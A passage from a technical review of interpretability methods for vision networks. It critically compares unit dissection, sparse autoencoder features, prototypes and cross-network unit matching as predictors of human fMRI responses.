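| Lawn | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 30 | 150 |

The IoU is 30/150, or 0.2. Both numbers are totals over all the images, so the false alarm on the lawn lowers the score.

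Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that the unit here would pass with only 7 of its 90 pixels on wheels, which would give a score of 7/173. But a high threshold would exclude units that detect common concepts. The unit's region covers only 0.5% of all positions, so if a concept covers 10% of them, even a unit whose whole region fell on the concept would score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

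Their most important experiment applied the rotation test to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. They rotated the axes at random and counted how many different concepts still had a detector. The number fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The network's own channels therefore match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts on the list.

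People broadly agreed with the automatic labels. Raters looked at 15 images with a unit's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted an earlier, human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, a second group of raters accepted the human description 91% of the time and the automatic label 71% of the time. In the first layer, raters accepted the automatic labels only 37% of the time, because the list of possible labels has few words for the simple patterns there.

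### How many filters does a concept need?

A unit can be the best available detector for dogs and still be a poor one. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same labelled images to compare the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer:

predicted region = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [filter k is above its threshold])

The bracketed term is 1 or 0 at each position, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted region is the set of positions where this value is above one half. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and scored them on another.

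In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88% at detecting whether an image contained it. The exceptions were mostly very small objects and concepts with few training examples. The combination's advantage is expected because it has 256 adjustable weights, so the number of filters needed is more informative. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) adopts 16 filters per concept for one of its baselines.

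A group of 16 filters out of 256 is small, but concepts share filters. One AlexNet filter is among the best for sheep, horses and cows, and appears to respond to the torso of a farm animal. Some sharing is unavoidable because there are far more concepts than filters. Which filters make up a concept's group also depends on the task, even within one layer of one network. The concept closest to "dog" was "cat" when the weights came from outlining, but "muzzle" when they came from deciding whether a dog was present.

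A search for single units would often find a few strong members of a concept's group. For about 82% of concepts in that layer, filters with a higher IoU on their own also tended to have a larger positive weight in the combination.

Combining filters matters most for networks trained without labels. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors among single units in such networks. Fong and Vedaldi found that combining filters improved scores five- or sixfold in these networks, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Networks trained without labels therefore appeared to lack some concepts partly because no single unit matched them.

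### Asking people to name groups of channels

The groups in *Net2Vec* depend on human labels. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) instead grouped channels without labels and then asked people what the groups showed. They used a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 trained to tell cats from dogs.

The researchers cut each photograph into patches and recorded which patches activated each channel most. They described each channel by its list of these positions over 512 photographs, then used k-means to group channels with similar lists, which gave 11 groups in ResNet-18 and 9 in VGG16. These are true unit groups, because their members respond in the same places. To display a group, the researchers switched off all the other groups, covered pieces of a photograph one at a time, and brightened the pieces that most affected the photograph's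 rank among others of its class.

Twenty-four people, 11 of them computer experts, viewed six groups of units from each network, with images of eight cats and eight dogs per group. They named the animal part in the bright regions. For every group, most votes went to fewer than three of the 13 possible parts, and experts and non-experts agreed. Eyes and muzzles were the most common answers.

But the highlighted parts often differed between cats and dogs. One VGG16 group highlighted eyes in cats but muzzles and paws in dogs, so "eye group" would be the wrong name. The task also has no chance level for comparison. A random group of channels might highlight faces too, because a network that separates cats from dogs probably relies heavily on them.

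A second experiment, on birds, did not need human votes. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained the same two designs to separate warblers from sparrows, using photographs in which 15 body parts were already marked. For each group, they took the 100 photographs with the strongest activity and found the marked part nearest to the centre of the bright region. On average, a group's two most frequent parts together accounted for 21% of the photographs in VGG16 and 19% in ResNet-18. About a quarter of the bright regions were centred outside the bird. If the rest were spread evenly over the 15 parts, any two parts would account for 10% of the photographs, and picking the top two afterwards raises that figure. The measure is crude, because the centre of a region that covers the whole head may lie nearest to the crown. Still, the result is much weaker evidence that groups match body parts than the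 votes on cats and dogs were.

The participants also compared the normal ResNet-18 with a biased one, trained on 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. When asked which network's pictures seemed to highlight only what matters for telling the animals apart, they picked the normal network 77% of the time (chance is 50%). The pictures are therefore useful for spotting a biased network, but they could be useful in this way even if the groups didn't match concepts.

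### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Almost any set of pictures suggests some name, so predicting which images activate a unit is a stricter test than naming what it responds to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses.

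People answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were natural photographs. Synthetic images optimised to excite the unit helped less. Larger networks and larger training sets brought no improvement, and two newer designs did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this task. They repeated it but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what activates it strongly. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing. They presumably ruled out whichever image looked like the weak examples, so some of the original 80% comes from elimination.

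Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the original scores, which were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret, but it ends up 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer ends up about 27 points above its own. This reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could have scored at most 40 points above its baseline, and the transformer 46. Measured as a share of that maximum, the two models are nearly equal, at 58% and 57%.

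### Sparse autoencoder features and single neurons

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that people cannot answer by ruling out an option. They also replaced single units with sparse autoencoder features, reasoning that units often mix several concepts. In one task, people studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, plus a synthetic image. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A click scores 100 at the feature's peak activity in that photograph and 50 where its activity is average. In the other task, people described the feature in their own words, and a language model measured how closely different people's descriptions agreed. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

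| Network | Trained with | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Object labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Object labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Only the images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Only the images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

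People could locate features in every network, but they did best with ViT-B, which was trained on object labels. They felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and agreement. Evidently, people can't reliably test a concept by looking at a coherent set of images and feeling sure of it. This matters because many comparisons with the brain use CLIP or DINOv2, and researchers often judge the groups in these networks by eye.

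Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas did better. The scoring method doesn't explain this, because random clicks on a feature with one small bright spot would score below 50 on average. But there were only six networks, and many other differences between them could be responsible.

Colin and colleagues did not test single units on the new tasks, so these results don't show whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to understand than single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that single neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, but vision networks may differ.

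The evidence suggests that individual channels in vision networks carry some meaning, but that most concepts need several of them. The rotation test supports the first point, because AlexNet's own channels matched concepts better than random directions did, and *Net2Vec* supports the second. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes newer networks similarly in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says that "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. If so, a small group would match the concept better than a single unit or a single autoencoder feature would, but this is a company's description, with no measured comparison.

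### Beyond the strongest responses

Nearly all of these tests rely on the images that activate a unit or group most. Suppose the top nine images for a group all show dogs. The group might also respond at half strength to thousands of images of rugs and teddy bears, and those weaker responses could make up most of what the next layer receives from it.

Fong and Vedaldi found that for many photographs containing a dog, the best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of exactly 0, often because no response passed the threshold. The score summed over the whole collection doesn't show these misses. They then picked examples from each tenth of the remaining scores. Combinations of filters produced sensible outlines of dogs and aeroplanes at almost every score level, while single filters did so only near the top.

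Clusters of patches also seem more visually consistent than filters, though less is known about them. Wang and colleagues looked at the best six patches for each cluster and at random patches from the 500 closest to its centre. They roughly judged about 70% of clusters to be visually consistent, compared with about 30% of filters, but even the 500 closest patches come from the top of the range. Zimmermann and colleagues made their prediction task harder by using less extreme images, and report that performance dropped sharply. The 80% figure therefore describes how well people understand a unit at its extremes.

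### Concepts missing from the list

A unit can only match a concept that somebody has labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects an understandable concept gets a low score if the concept is missing from their collection. Sometimes the unit gets the nearest available label instead. For example, people described one AlexNet unit as detecting horizontal lines, but its automatic label was "crosswalk".

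Adding labels helps, but it can also bias the test toward finding matches. The vehicle parts that Wang and colleagues defined include wheels and headlights, but also "front bumper and ground" and a windscreen with a line running from top left to bottom right. They designed each part to represent one visual pattern, and k-means is also used to find such patterns. A cluster that matches "front bumper and ground" is a consistent visual pattern, but few people would call it a car part.

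### Can the network do without the match?

A good match shows that a researcher can read a concept from a group, but not that the network uses the group for that concept. For example, Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights in *Net2Vec* separately from the network, so the next layer need not combine the filters in the same way. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features it finds in networks like CLIP and DINOv2 as hypotheses to test. The most direct way to test whether a network uses a group for a concept is to lesion the group, which means disabling its units.

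Colin and colleagues choose features that matter to a classifier's decisions, but they trained that classifier themselves on top of an already trained network. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also examine how the output changes when they switch off all groups but one. This shows what a group can contribute alone, but other groups might supply the same information if that group were removed.

A layer can lose most of its concept detectors without changing the network's performance. The rotated layer of AlexNet has 80% fewer concept detectors than the original, but if the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs are exactly the same as before.

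## Which network features predict which brain regions?

An encoding model can also undo a rotation of a layer's channels by rotating its regression weights to match, and it then predicts every voxel as well as before. Encoding weights therefore show which directions in a layer's activity predict a brain region, but not whether the network has channels devoted to it.

### How FactorTopy chooses features for a voxel

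Fitting a separate weight to every number in a network is hopeless. The 12 layers, 197 rows and 768 channels of a typical vision transformer come to about 1.8 million numbers per image. Yang and colleagues had 27,750 brain responses for each of three people, and they set aside a fifth of those for validation and testing. Their method, FactorTopy, replaces the millions of weights with a few separate choices per voxel:

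1. A learned linear map for each layer converts its 768 channels into 128 channels that all layers share. Without this step it would make no sense to average over layers, because channel 5 in one layer has nothing to do with channel 5 in the next.
2. The model picks one point in the image for the voxel and reads off the values there, interpolating between neighbouring patches.
3. It gives every layer a weight ω, and the weights add up to 1.
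4. It sets a balance α, between 0 and 1, between the patch values and the class token.
5. It multiplies the resulting 128 numbers by the voxel's own channel weights w and adds them up, plus a constant b.

For voxel i this gives

vᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ) · patchᵢₗ + αᵢ · classₗ]

predicted response = wᵢ · vᵢ + bᵢ

Suppose a voxel has weights of 0.8 on layer 4 and 0.2 on layer 5, and an α of 0.1. At the chosen point, one shared channel has a value of 5 in layer 4 and 3 in layer 5. Its values in the class token are 1 in layer 4 and 2 in layer 5. Layer 4 then contributes 0.8 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) = 3.68 and layer 5 contributes 0.2 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.58, so the channel's value for this voxel is 4.26.

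For the first four steps, small networks take each voxel's three coordinates in the brain and output its image position, layer weights and balance. Neighbouring voxels have nearly the same coordinates, so they get nearly the same values. Only w and b are fitted separately for each voxel.

Yang and colleagues tested how much each part matters by replacing it with a plain average, using a large CLIP model. The scores are R² on single showings, without correction for noise:

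| Version | All voxels | Lower part of V1 | Body area (EBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FactorTopy | 0.132 | 0.205 | 0.175 |
| No smoothing across neighbours | 0.130 | 0.197 | 0.174 |
| No choice of layer | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.174 |
| No choice of image position | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.175 |
| No choice between patches and class token | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.177 |

Position accounts for more than half of the score in V1 and none of it in the EBA. Smoothing hardly improves prediction anywhere, but it makes the choices more definite, so a brain map coloured by layer is easier to read. In a 12-layer CLIP model, layer 4 predicts V1 best, and the last two layers predict the body and face areas best.

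The layer maps depend on how the model is trained. Without a penalty, the model tends to select the last layer for every voxel, so Yang and colleagues added one that keeps the layer weights spread out early in training. When they phased it out too soon, the score for CLIP fell from 0.131 to 0.093. With the penalty, three runs from different random starts gave consistent maps for two of the three people. The maps were less stable for the third person, whose responses were the hardest to predict.

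### Twenty groups of voxels

After training, each voxel has 128 channel weights. Yang and colleagues compared these weights between every pair of voxels, used k-means to form 1,000 small groups, and merged these step by step until 20 were left. The groups contain voxels, not channels, and each of the 128 "channels" is itself a learned mixture of the network's own channels, tuned to predict brain responses.

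In CLIP, DINOv2, MoCo and the image generator Stable Diffusion, the same channels predict face and body regions. Predictions of early visual areas use a less varied set of channels than predictions of higher areas do, but more varied positions. The groups in early visual cortex are usually the same on the left and right sides of the brain, though not with SAM or MAE.

The symmetry is the most persuasive of these, because smoothing can't have produced it. Corresponding points in the two halves of the brain are far apart, and the channel weights are not smoothed. The pattern in the early areas is partly a result of the model's design. FactorTopy stores position separately, so two V1 voxels that respond to the same kind of edge in different places can have nearly identical channel weights. A model with a weight for every channel at every position would have made them look unrelated.

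The shared channels for faces and bodies are harder to interpret. Faces and bodies usually appear together in NSD's photographs, so we would expect similar weights even if the two regions did quite different things.

Yang and colleagues write that the clusters "largely align well" with known brain regions, but they don't measure the overlap. They could have used the intersection over union from the last section, with a localizer's outline of the FFA in place of a labelled object. The result would need a baseline, since 20 patches spread over the visual cortex would partly overlap the known regions wherever they fell. The borders between clusters are also partly arbitrary. Doubling one of the 128 shared channels and halving every voxel's weight on it would leave all predictions unchanged, but it would change the distances between voxels and could move some of them into other clusters.

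Yang and colleagues took the weights of all voxels in a region, reduced them to three main components, and coloured photographs by how strongly each patch matched each component. The V1 pictures show edges, the V4 pictures show segments of objects, and the FFA pictures show faces, including fish faces when the network is DINOv2. Other regions fit their names less well. The pictures for the OFA, a face region, separate the main object from the background, and those for the VWFA, the word region, mostly vary with whether the photograph contains a person. All of this is judged by eye, but the VWFA result suggests that the weights partly reflect the choice of photographs, which contain many people and little text.

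### Matching each voxel to a single feature

In 2025, Mao and colleagues used a more direct method, SAE-BrainMap. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of six networks, using ImageNet photographs and no brain data. Then they showed the networks the photographs that NSD's participants had seen, and paired each voxel with the feature whose activity over those photographs was most similar to the voxel's response.

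The measure is the cosine between the two lists of responses after both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a common spread, which makes it essentially an ordinary correlation.

The comparison leaves out the ReLU step that zeroes negative values, so a feature is just a weighted sum of the layer's channels. The sparsity penalty shaped the weights during training, but the activity that Mao and colleagues compare with the brain is no longer sparse. Their method is best seen as an encoding model that must choose its weights from a fixed set, which has 12,288 options for a transformer layer.

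The table gives averages over the eight participants. The last column compares the matched features with the weights of ordinary encoding models.

| Network | Best feature, average voxel | Best feature, best voxel | Fitted encoding model, average voxel | Agreement with encoding weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.233 | 0.565 | 0.275 | 0.188 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.231 | 0.588 | 0.190 | 0.357 |
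| MAE | 0.225 | 0.513 | 0.223 | 0.501 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.486 | 0.264 | 0.194 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.207 | 0.473 | 0.259 | 0.216 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.430 | 0.242 | 0.371 |

The abstract gives a maximum similarity of 0.76, which is for the best single voxel in one participant and the best feature from any network. This is hard to reconcile with the individual networks' results, because none of the six gets above 0.644 for that participant. The maximum over six networks should be no higher than the highest individual maximum, yet the combined figure is higher than that for all eight participants. Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the combined figure includes networks that they did not list.

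The averages are more informative. A correlation of 0.233 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in a voxel's response, while the average noise ceiling in NSD's visual cortex is 36%. For the CLIP transformer, a single feature achieves most of the fitted model's score of 0.275, which is impressive if the two scores are comparable, but they may not be. With MAE and ResNet-50, the single feature scores higher than the fitted model. That shouldn't happen on equal terms, because a fitted model could always copy the weights of the best feature. Either the regression was poorly fitted or the single features had an unfair advantage.

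### Picking the best match from thousands

Mao and colleagues chose the best feature for each voxel and scored it on the same photographs, which gave that feature a clear advantage. The highest of many noisy scores is too high on average, because a feature is more likely to be chosen when noise raises its score.

The size of the effect depends on the number of photographs. Over n photographs, a feature that has nothing to do with a voxel will still have a small correlation with it, typically about 1/√n in either direction. If there are m such features and they are independent, the best of them will on average reach a correlation of up to about

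√(2 ln m / n)

With 12,288 features and only 100 photographs, the highest correlation expected by chance is 0.43, so a meaningless dictionary would look like a good match to the brain. With 9,000 photographs, roughly the number shown to each participant and no one else, it drops to 0.05. Searching all 12 layers of a transformer raises the number of features to about 147,000 but barely changes the result. So this kind of luck can't explain averages above 0.2, though it could explain small differences between networks, like the 0.002 between the two CLIP models.

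Choosing from so many features creates a bigger problem that more photographs don't solve. A layer of CLIP contains a lot of information about faces, food and scenes, so among thousands of different weighted sums of its channels, some are bound to track a face-selective voxel fairly well, whether or not any of them stands for a concept. How well random sums would track the voxel depends on the layer. If a few dimensions account for most of the layer's variation, many random sums will resemble each other, and useful ones will be easy to find by chance.

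Two controls would deal with this. The first is to choose each voxel's feature on half of the photographs and score it on the other half, so that chance matches in the selection don't inflate the score. The second is to repeat the search with the same number of random weighted sums from the same layer, and again with an untrained network. If random sums also averaged 0.2, the similarity would reflect the layer's general content rather than anything specific to the sparse features.

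Mao and colleagues report neither control, but similar comparisons exist for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.285 for sparse features and 0.251 for PCA, a significant but modest difference. A much smaller set of features, based on about 100 questions, reached 0.278, not significantly different from the sparse features. The missing tests on vision networks should be feasible because the pretrained autoencoders from *SAEs-BrainMap*, the 2026 version of the project, are public.

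### Do the matched features fit the regions?

Mao and colleagues computed the agreement scores in the table using representational similarity analysis, applied to pairs of voxels instead of pairs of images. For every pair of voxels, they measured how much the weights of the two matched features differ and how much the two voxels' encoding weights differ. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of differences. It is 1 if both methods order the pairs of voxels the same way, and about 0 if the orderings are unrelated.

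The comparison uses the encoding weights as the ground truth for what each voxel does. That is too generous, because both sets of weights come from the same brain responses and the same layer, so some agreement is almost guaranteed. Given that, an agreement of 0.19 for CLIP and DINOv2 is low. For CLIP, it also varies a lot between people, from 0.05 to 0.25.

In the last layer of the CLIP transformer, Mao and colleagues found the features most similar to five brain regions: the FFA, the EBA, the VWFA, the retrosplenial cortex (a scene region) and a region that responds to food. The five photographs that most activate each feature show faces, bodies, words, scenes and food respectively. Finding these matches required only the brain responses and someone to look at the photographs, without a localizer for the network or labels for the features. But the top five photographs don't show what activates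 a feature less strongly.

Matching in the other direction, from a feature to all voxels, gives less clear results. The face and body features have similar brain maps, and the food feature also matches early visual cortex. Mao and colleagues suggest that recognising food requires a lot of low-level information. Another possibility is that food photographs tend to be colourful, textured close-ups, which would activate early visual areas whatever they showed.

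A high agreement score also does not mean that a network's features match the concepts a region is known for. MAE has by far the highest agreement, but the photographs show that its last layer has no suitable features for the body, scene or word regions. The features that best match those regions respond to low-level patterns instead. The clearest concepts are in the CLIP transformer, which has the lowest agreement.

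Mao and colleagues also recorded which layer contains each voxel's best match. They report that in all the networks, early layers match early visual areas and later layers match the category regions, with scores between 0.87 and 0.94 out of 1. However, a network with no such hierarchy can also score high. Each score is the cosine between the voxels' layer numbers and a list that has 0 for every voxel in V1 to V4 and 1 for every voxel in a category region. If all voxels matched the same layer, the score would be the square root of the share of voxels in category regions, which is 0.77 for a share of 60%.

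The layer maps also depend on the method. The maps from SAE-BrainMap and FactorTopy have a similarity of about 0.7 for CLIP and the ImageNet classifier, but only 0.22 for MAE and SAM.

The 2026 version, *SAEs-BrainMap* (Mao, 2026), takes the 100 features that correlate most with a region, instead of only the best one, and uses CLIP with text prompts to check whether the images that activate them most strongly fit the region's known function. This is a fairer test than judging one feature by five photographs. The abstract still calls the alignment "robust", but the evidence better fits the slides' description of a subset of features whose selectivity "appears to be consistent" with known preferences.

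### Prototypes instead of sparse features

*Prototypes of the Mind* (Chen, Ahn and Tsao, 2026) describes images using 1,000 learned visual patterns, called prototypes. The method starts with patch vectors from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and merges them into an 8 by 8 grid. Four self-attention layers then add context from other positions. At each position, the method compares the result with every prototype, keeps the 128 closest and scales their weights to add up to 1. Training adjusts the prototypes to help predict the features of the next patch in reading order.

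A linear encoding model then applies learned weights to the 64 positions and predicts each voxel's response from the prototypes. Averaged over eight regions and eight people, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.394 with prototypes and 0.338 with the raw DINOv3 features. The noise ceiling was about 0.57. A more complicated nonlinear model from other researchers, built on DINOv2, reached about 0.45.

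The improvement is surprising because simplifying a network's features usually reduces accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the extra attention layers, which the raw features didn't have. Chen and colleagues also trained the prototypes on COCO, the source of NSD's photographs, so the prototypes had probably been fitted to many of the test images, though not to the brain responses. The gain was nearly universal, but with two other networks in place of this version of DINOv3, prototypes did slightly worse than raw features in the retrosplenial cortex.

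For one participant, Chen and colleagues also refitted the model using only the few prototypes with the largest weights for each region:

| Region | Correlation with 4 prototypes | With 64 | With all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA-2 (second part of the face area) | 0.358 | 0.427 | 0.516 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.295 | 0.365 | 0.506 |
| VWFA-1 (first part of the word area) | 0.161 | 0.281 | 0.390 |
| PPA (places) | 0.126 | 0.327 | 0.424 |
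| OPA (places) | 0.118 | 0.251 | 0.414 |

Four prototypes reach more than two thirds of the full correlation in the second face area, but less than a third in the two place areas. So a small group of features comes much closer to accounting for a face region than for a place region, at least in this person. The place areas might respond to a wider range of things, or the dictionary might divide scenes among more features than it does faces.

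Chen and colleagues then edited photographs by changing their prototypes and generating new images. Removing the face prototypes removed faces while leaving most of the scene intact, and strengthening them made eyes and mouths appear on objects, which shows that the prototypes control what is in the image. Strengthening them also raised the predicted response of face regions by 0.81 in relative terms, compared with 0.24 for random prototypes. But these predictions came from the same encoding model that had picked out the face prototypes, and nobody viewed the edited images in a scanner, so the experiment doesn't show that a real face region would respond as predicted.

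Chen and colleagues also tested a standard sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3 features. For three regions, they compared the five sparse features that had the largest encoding weights to the top five prototypes. The sparse features often mixed meanings. The OFA features responded to text as well as faces, and the EBA features showed close-up faces or animals that were hardly moving. The PPA features were more consistent and mostly showed outdoor scenes. The prototypes showed close-up faces for the OFA and sports scenes for the EBA.

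Chen and colleagues write that prototypes also predict brain responses better than the sparse autoencoder, but they publish no prediction score for the autoencoder. The 0.338 score is for the raw features, so the size of any advantage over sparse features is unknown. They judged the meanings by eye, and for the prototypes they used CLIP to select 20 similar images from the 50 strongest, which makes a set look more coherent. However, they show that the meanings stay the same without this step.

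Some prototypes fit their region poorly too. The top ones for the VWFA, the word area, mostly show food. Chen and colleagues suggest that pictures of food and strings of letters share dense textures and repeated round shapes.

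## Do different networks share the same groups?

Encoding models built on CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE can all predict the same voxels, even though CLIP was trained to match images with captions and MAE to fill in hidden image patches. One possible reason is that the networks contain the same features. If so, a group found in one network should have a counterpart in the others and would be less likely to be a quirk of one training run.

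### Matching single units

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) searched for shared features one unit at a time, without brain data. It compared a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, with five networks that analyse images, including versions of CLIP, DINO and MAE. The generator made 1,600 pictures, and the other networks processed them. This gave a map of where each unit was active in each picture. The study resized the maps to a common grid and correlated each unit in the generator with each unit in the other networks, across all pictures and positions.

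They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. They counted a generator unit as shared only if it had a partner in each of the five networks, then merged generator units that duplicated each other. This typically left around 50 concepts, including noses, ears, outlines, shading, skin tone and the colour red. The units matching red include number 131 in the first layer of a DINO transformer and number 2,949 in the second layer of MAE.

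Fifty is a small number, since a transformer of this size has nearly 37,000 such units (12 layers of 3,072). But the test only finds features that line up with single units in every network. If we randomly rotated 768 uncorrelated channels with equal spread, the typical correlation between an old channel and a new one would be about 0.04. Two networks could therefore hold identical information and have almost no units in common. So a missing match doesn't show that a feature is missing, though a match is good evidence that the networks share some of their axes.

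Matched units may not respond to the concept they appear to share. *Rosetta Neurons* shows a dog whose tongue is hidden, yet the "tongue" units of both the generator and a DINO network are active where the tongue would normally be. Both units may respond to the surrounding muzzle.

### Shared units in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using 50,000 pictures and a stricter rule that two units had to be each other's best match. They compared CLIP models, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder called Pixio with diffusion models, a type of image generator on which the original method had failed. The networks had between 80 million and 5 billion adjustable weights.

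Larger networks had more shared units, but their number grew more slowly than the total number of units. It scaled as the total raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many units had only three to five times as many shared ones.

They also measured how many matches occur by chance. When they shuffled one network's responses, so that they were comparing responses to different pieces of the pictures, only 20 to 100 pairs were left. Untrained networks also produced few pairs, and the number did not rise steadily with size. The matches therefore depend on what the networks learned. But matched units may be only weakly correlated, because the rule pairs two units whenever neither has a better partner, however low their correlation.

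Using generated pictures seems to make little difference. For one CLIP model and one DINOv2 model, generated pictures gave about 93% as many pairs as real photographs, and the two sets of pairs had an overlap of roughly 0.8.

The same paper gives exact counts for language models. Two copies of Pythia that started from different random values shared 3,156 of their 36,864 units, or 9%, compared with 97 units before training. In a larger version, the share was 5%. If vision networks are similar, most units have no counterpart even in a network of the same design trained on the same data.

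Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share by competition for space. They assume that a network represents more features than it has units, so only some features can have a unit mostly to themselves. The r-th most important feature has an importance wᵣ that falls as 1/r^β, and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single unit isolates it. Training is supposed to maximise

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ)

while the sum of all sᵣ can grow only in proportion to the number of units, N. Because of the logarithm, cleaning up a muddled feature gains more than polishing a clean one of the same importance. The number of features clean enough to match across networks then grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, four times as many units give twice as many shared ones. The observed exponents would require a β between about 1.4 and 2, but the paper has no separate measurement of β for real networks, so the fit is a weak test of the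 theory.

The theory also predicts that as networks grow, shared units become purer and other units become more mixed. To test this, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated each unit and asked whether they had a single visual feature in common. In larger networks, it answered yes more often for shared units and less often for the others. This supports the prediction, but only for the units' strongest responses.

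DINOv3 is an exception, because its number of shared units does not rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect the reason is an extra constraint in its training that keeps internal features close to their state earlier in training. If they are right, the number of shared units depends on the training method as well as the images.

### Bringing three networks into one space

One network may store a feature in a single channel while another spreads it over several, so matching units one to one would miss it. Yang and colleagues' method, AlignedCut, therefore compares whole patterns across channels. The raw patterns from different networks can't be compared directly, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. If a patch showing a person has the values (0, 0, 4) in one network and (4, 0, 0) in another, their cosine similarity is 0, even if both fours represent "person".

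AlignedCut learns a linear map for each of the 12 layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, 36 maps in all, which carry the channels into a shared set. Brain responses supply the training signal. The model predicts the voxels of one person, the first participant in NSD, as

predicted response = β · (average of Wₗvₚₗ over all layers l and patches p) + b

where vₚₗ holds the 768 channel values of patch p in layer l, and Wₗ is the map for that layer. The voxel weights β are the same for all layers and networks, so a shared channel has to mean roughly the same thing wherever it comes from. In the example, the maps can send both fours to the same shared channel, and the cosine becomes 1.

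The channel values come only from each layer's self-attention step and leave out what the layer passes on unchanged from the previous one, so any similarity between consecutive layers isn't merely the result of copying.

Predicting the brain well does not guarantee good groups, so training also includes the penalty for changing the leading eigenvectors, which is

‖X_b X_bᵀ − X_a X_aᵀ‖

where X_b and X_a contain the six leading eigenvectors of the affinity table before and after alignment, for 100 randomly chosen patches at a time. Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two patches are according to those eigenvectors. The penalty thus preserves which patches belong together but allows the eigenvectors themselves to rotate. A further weighting emphasises pairs of patches that were unlike each other to begin with, because falsely linking two separate groups does more damage than strengthening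 a link within one.

The penalty also improved the brain predictions. These are the R² scores, with an uncertainty of 0.001:

| Strength of the penalty | V1 | V4 | Body area (EBA) | All voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.181 | 0.295 | 0.196 |

The improvement from 0.188 to 0.196 is small, and scores in the body area hardly change. Preserving the networks' own structure therefore doesn't make brain prediction worse overall and improves it in the early visual areas.

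### Clustering seven million patches

Yang and colleagues then applied normalized cut to the seven million rows from their 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A full table of affinities would have about 50 trillion entries and take about 200 terabytes at four bytes each, so they computed the eigenvectors for a sample of 50,000 rows, which needs a table of only 2.5 billion entries.

Each remaining item's value is then the average of the eigenvector values of the 100 sampled items most similar to it, weighted by affinity. With only two such neighbours, with affinities of 0.9 and 0.6 and values of 0.5 and 0.2, the new item's value would be (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) / 1.5, or 0.38. The eigenvectors are no longer exactly perpendicular, but the calculation takes ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

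If the sample is spread evenly, it contains on average fewer than two patches per photograph from each layer of each network. That should be enough to capture patterns that recur in many photographs, such as foreground and background. Rare objects could have few or no patches in the sample, and their patches would then take on the values of something else.

### Foreground before categories

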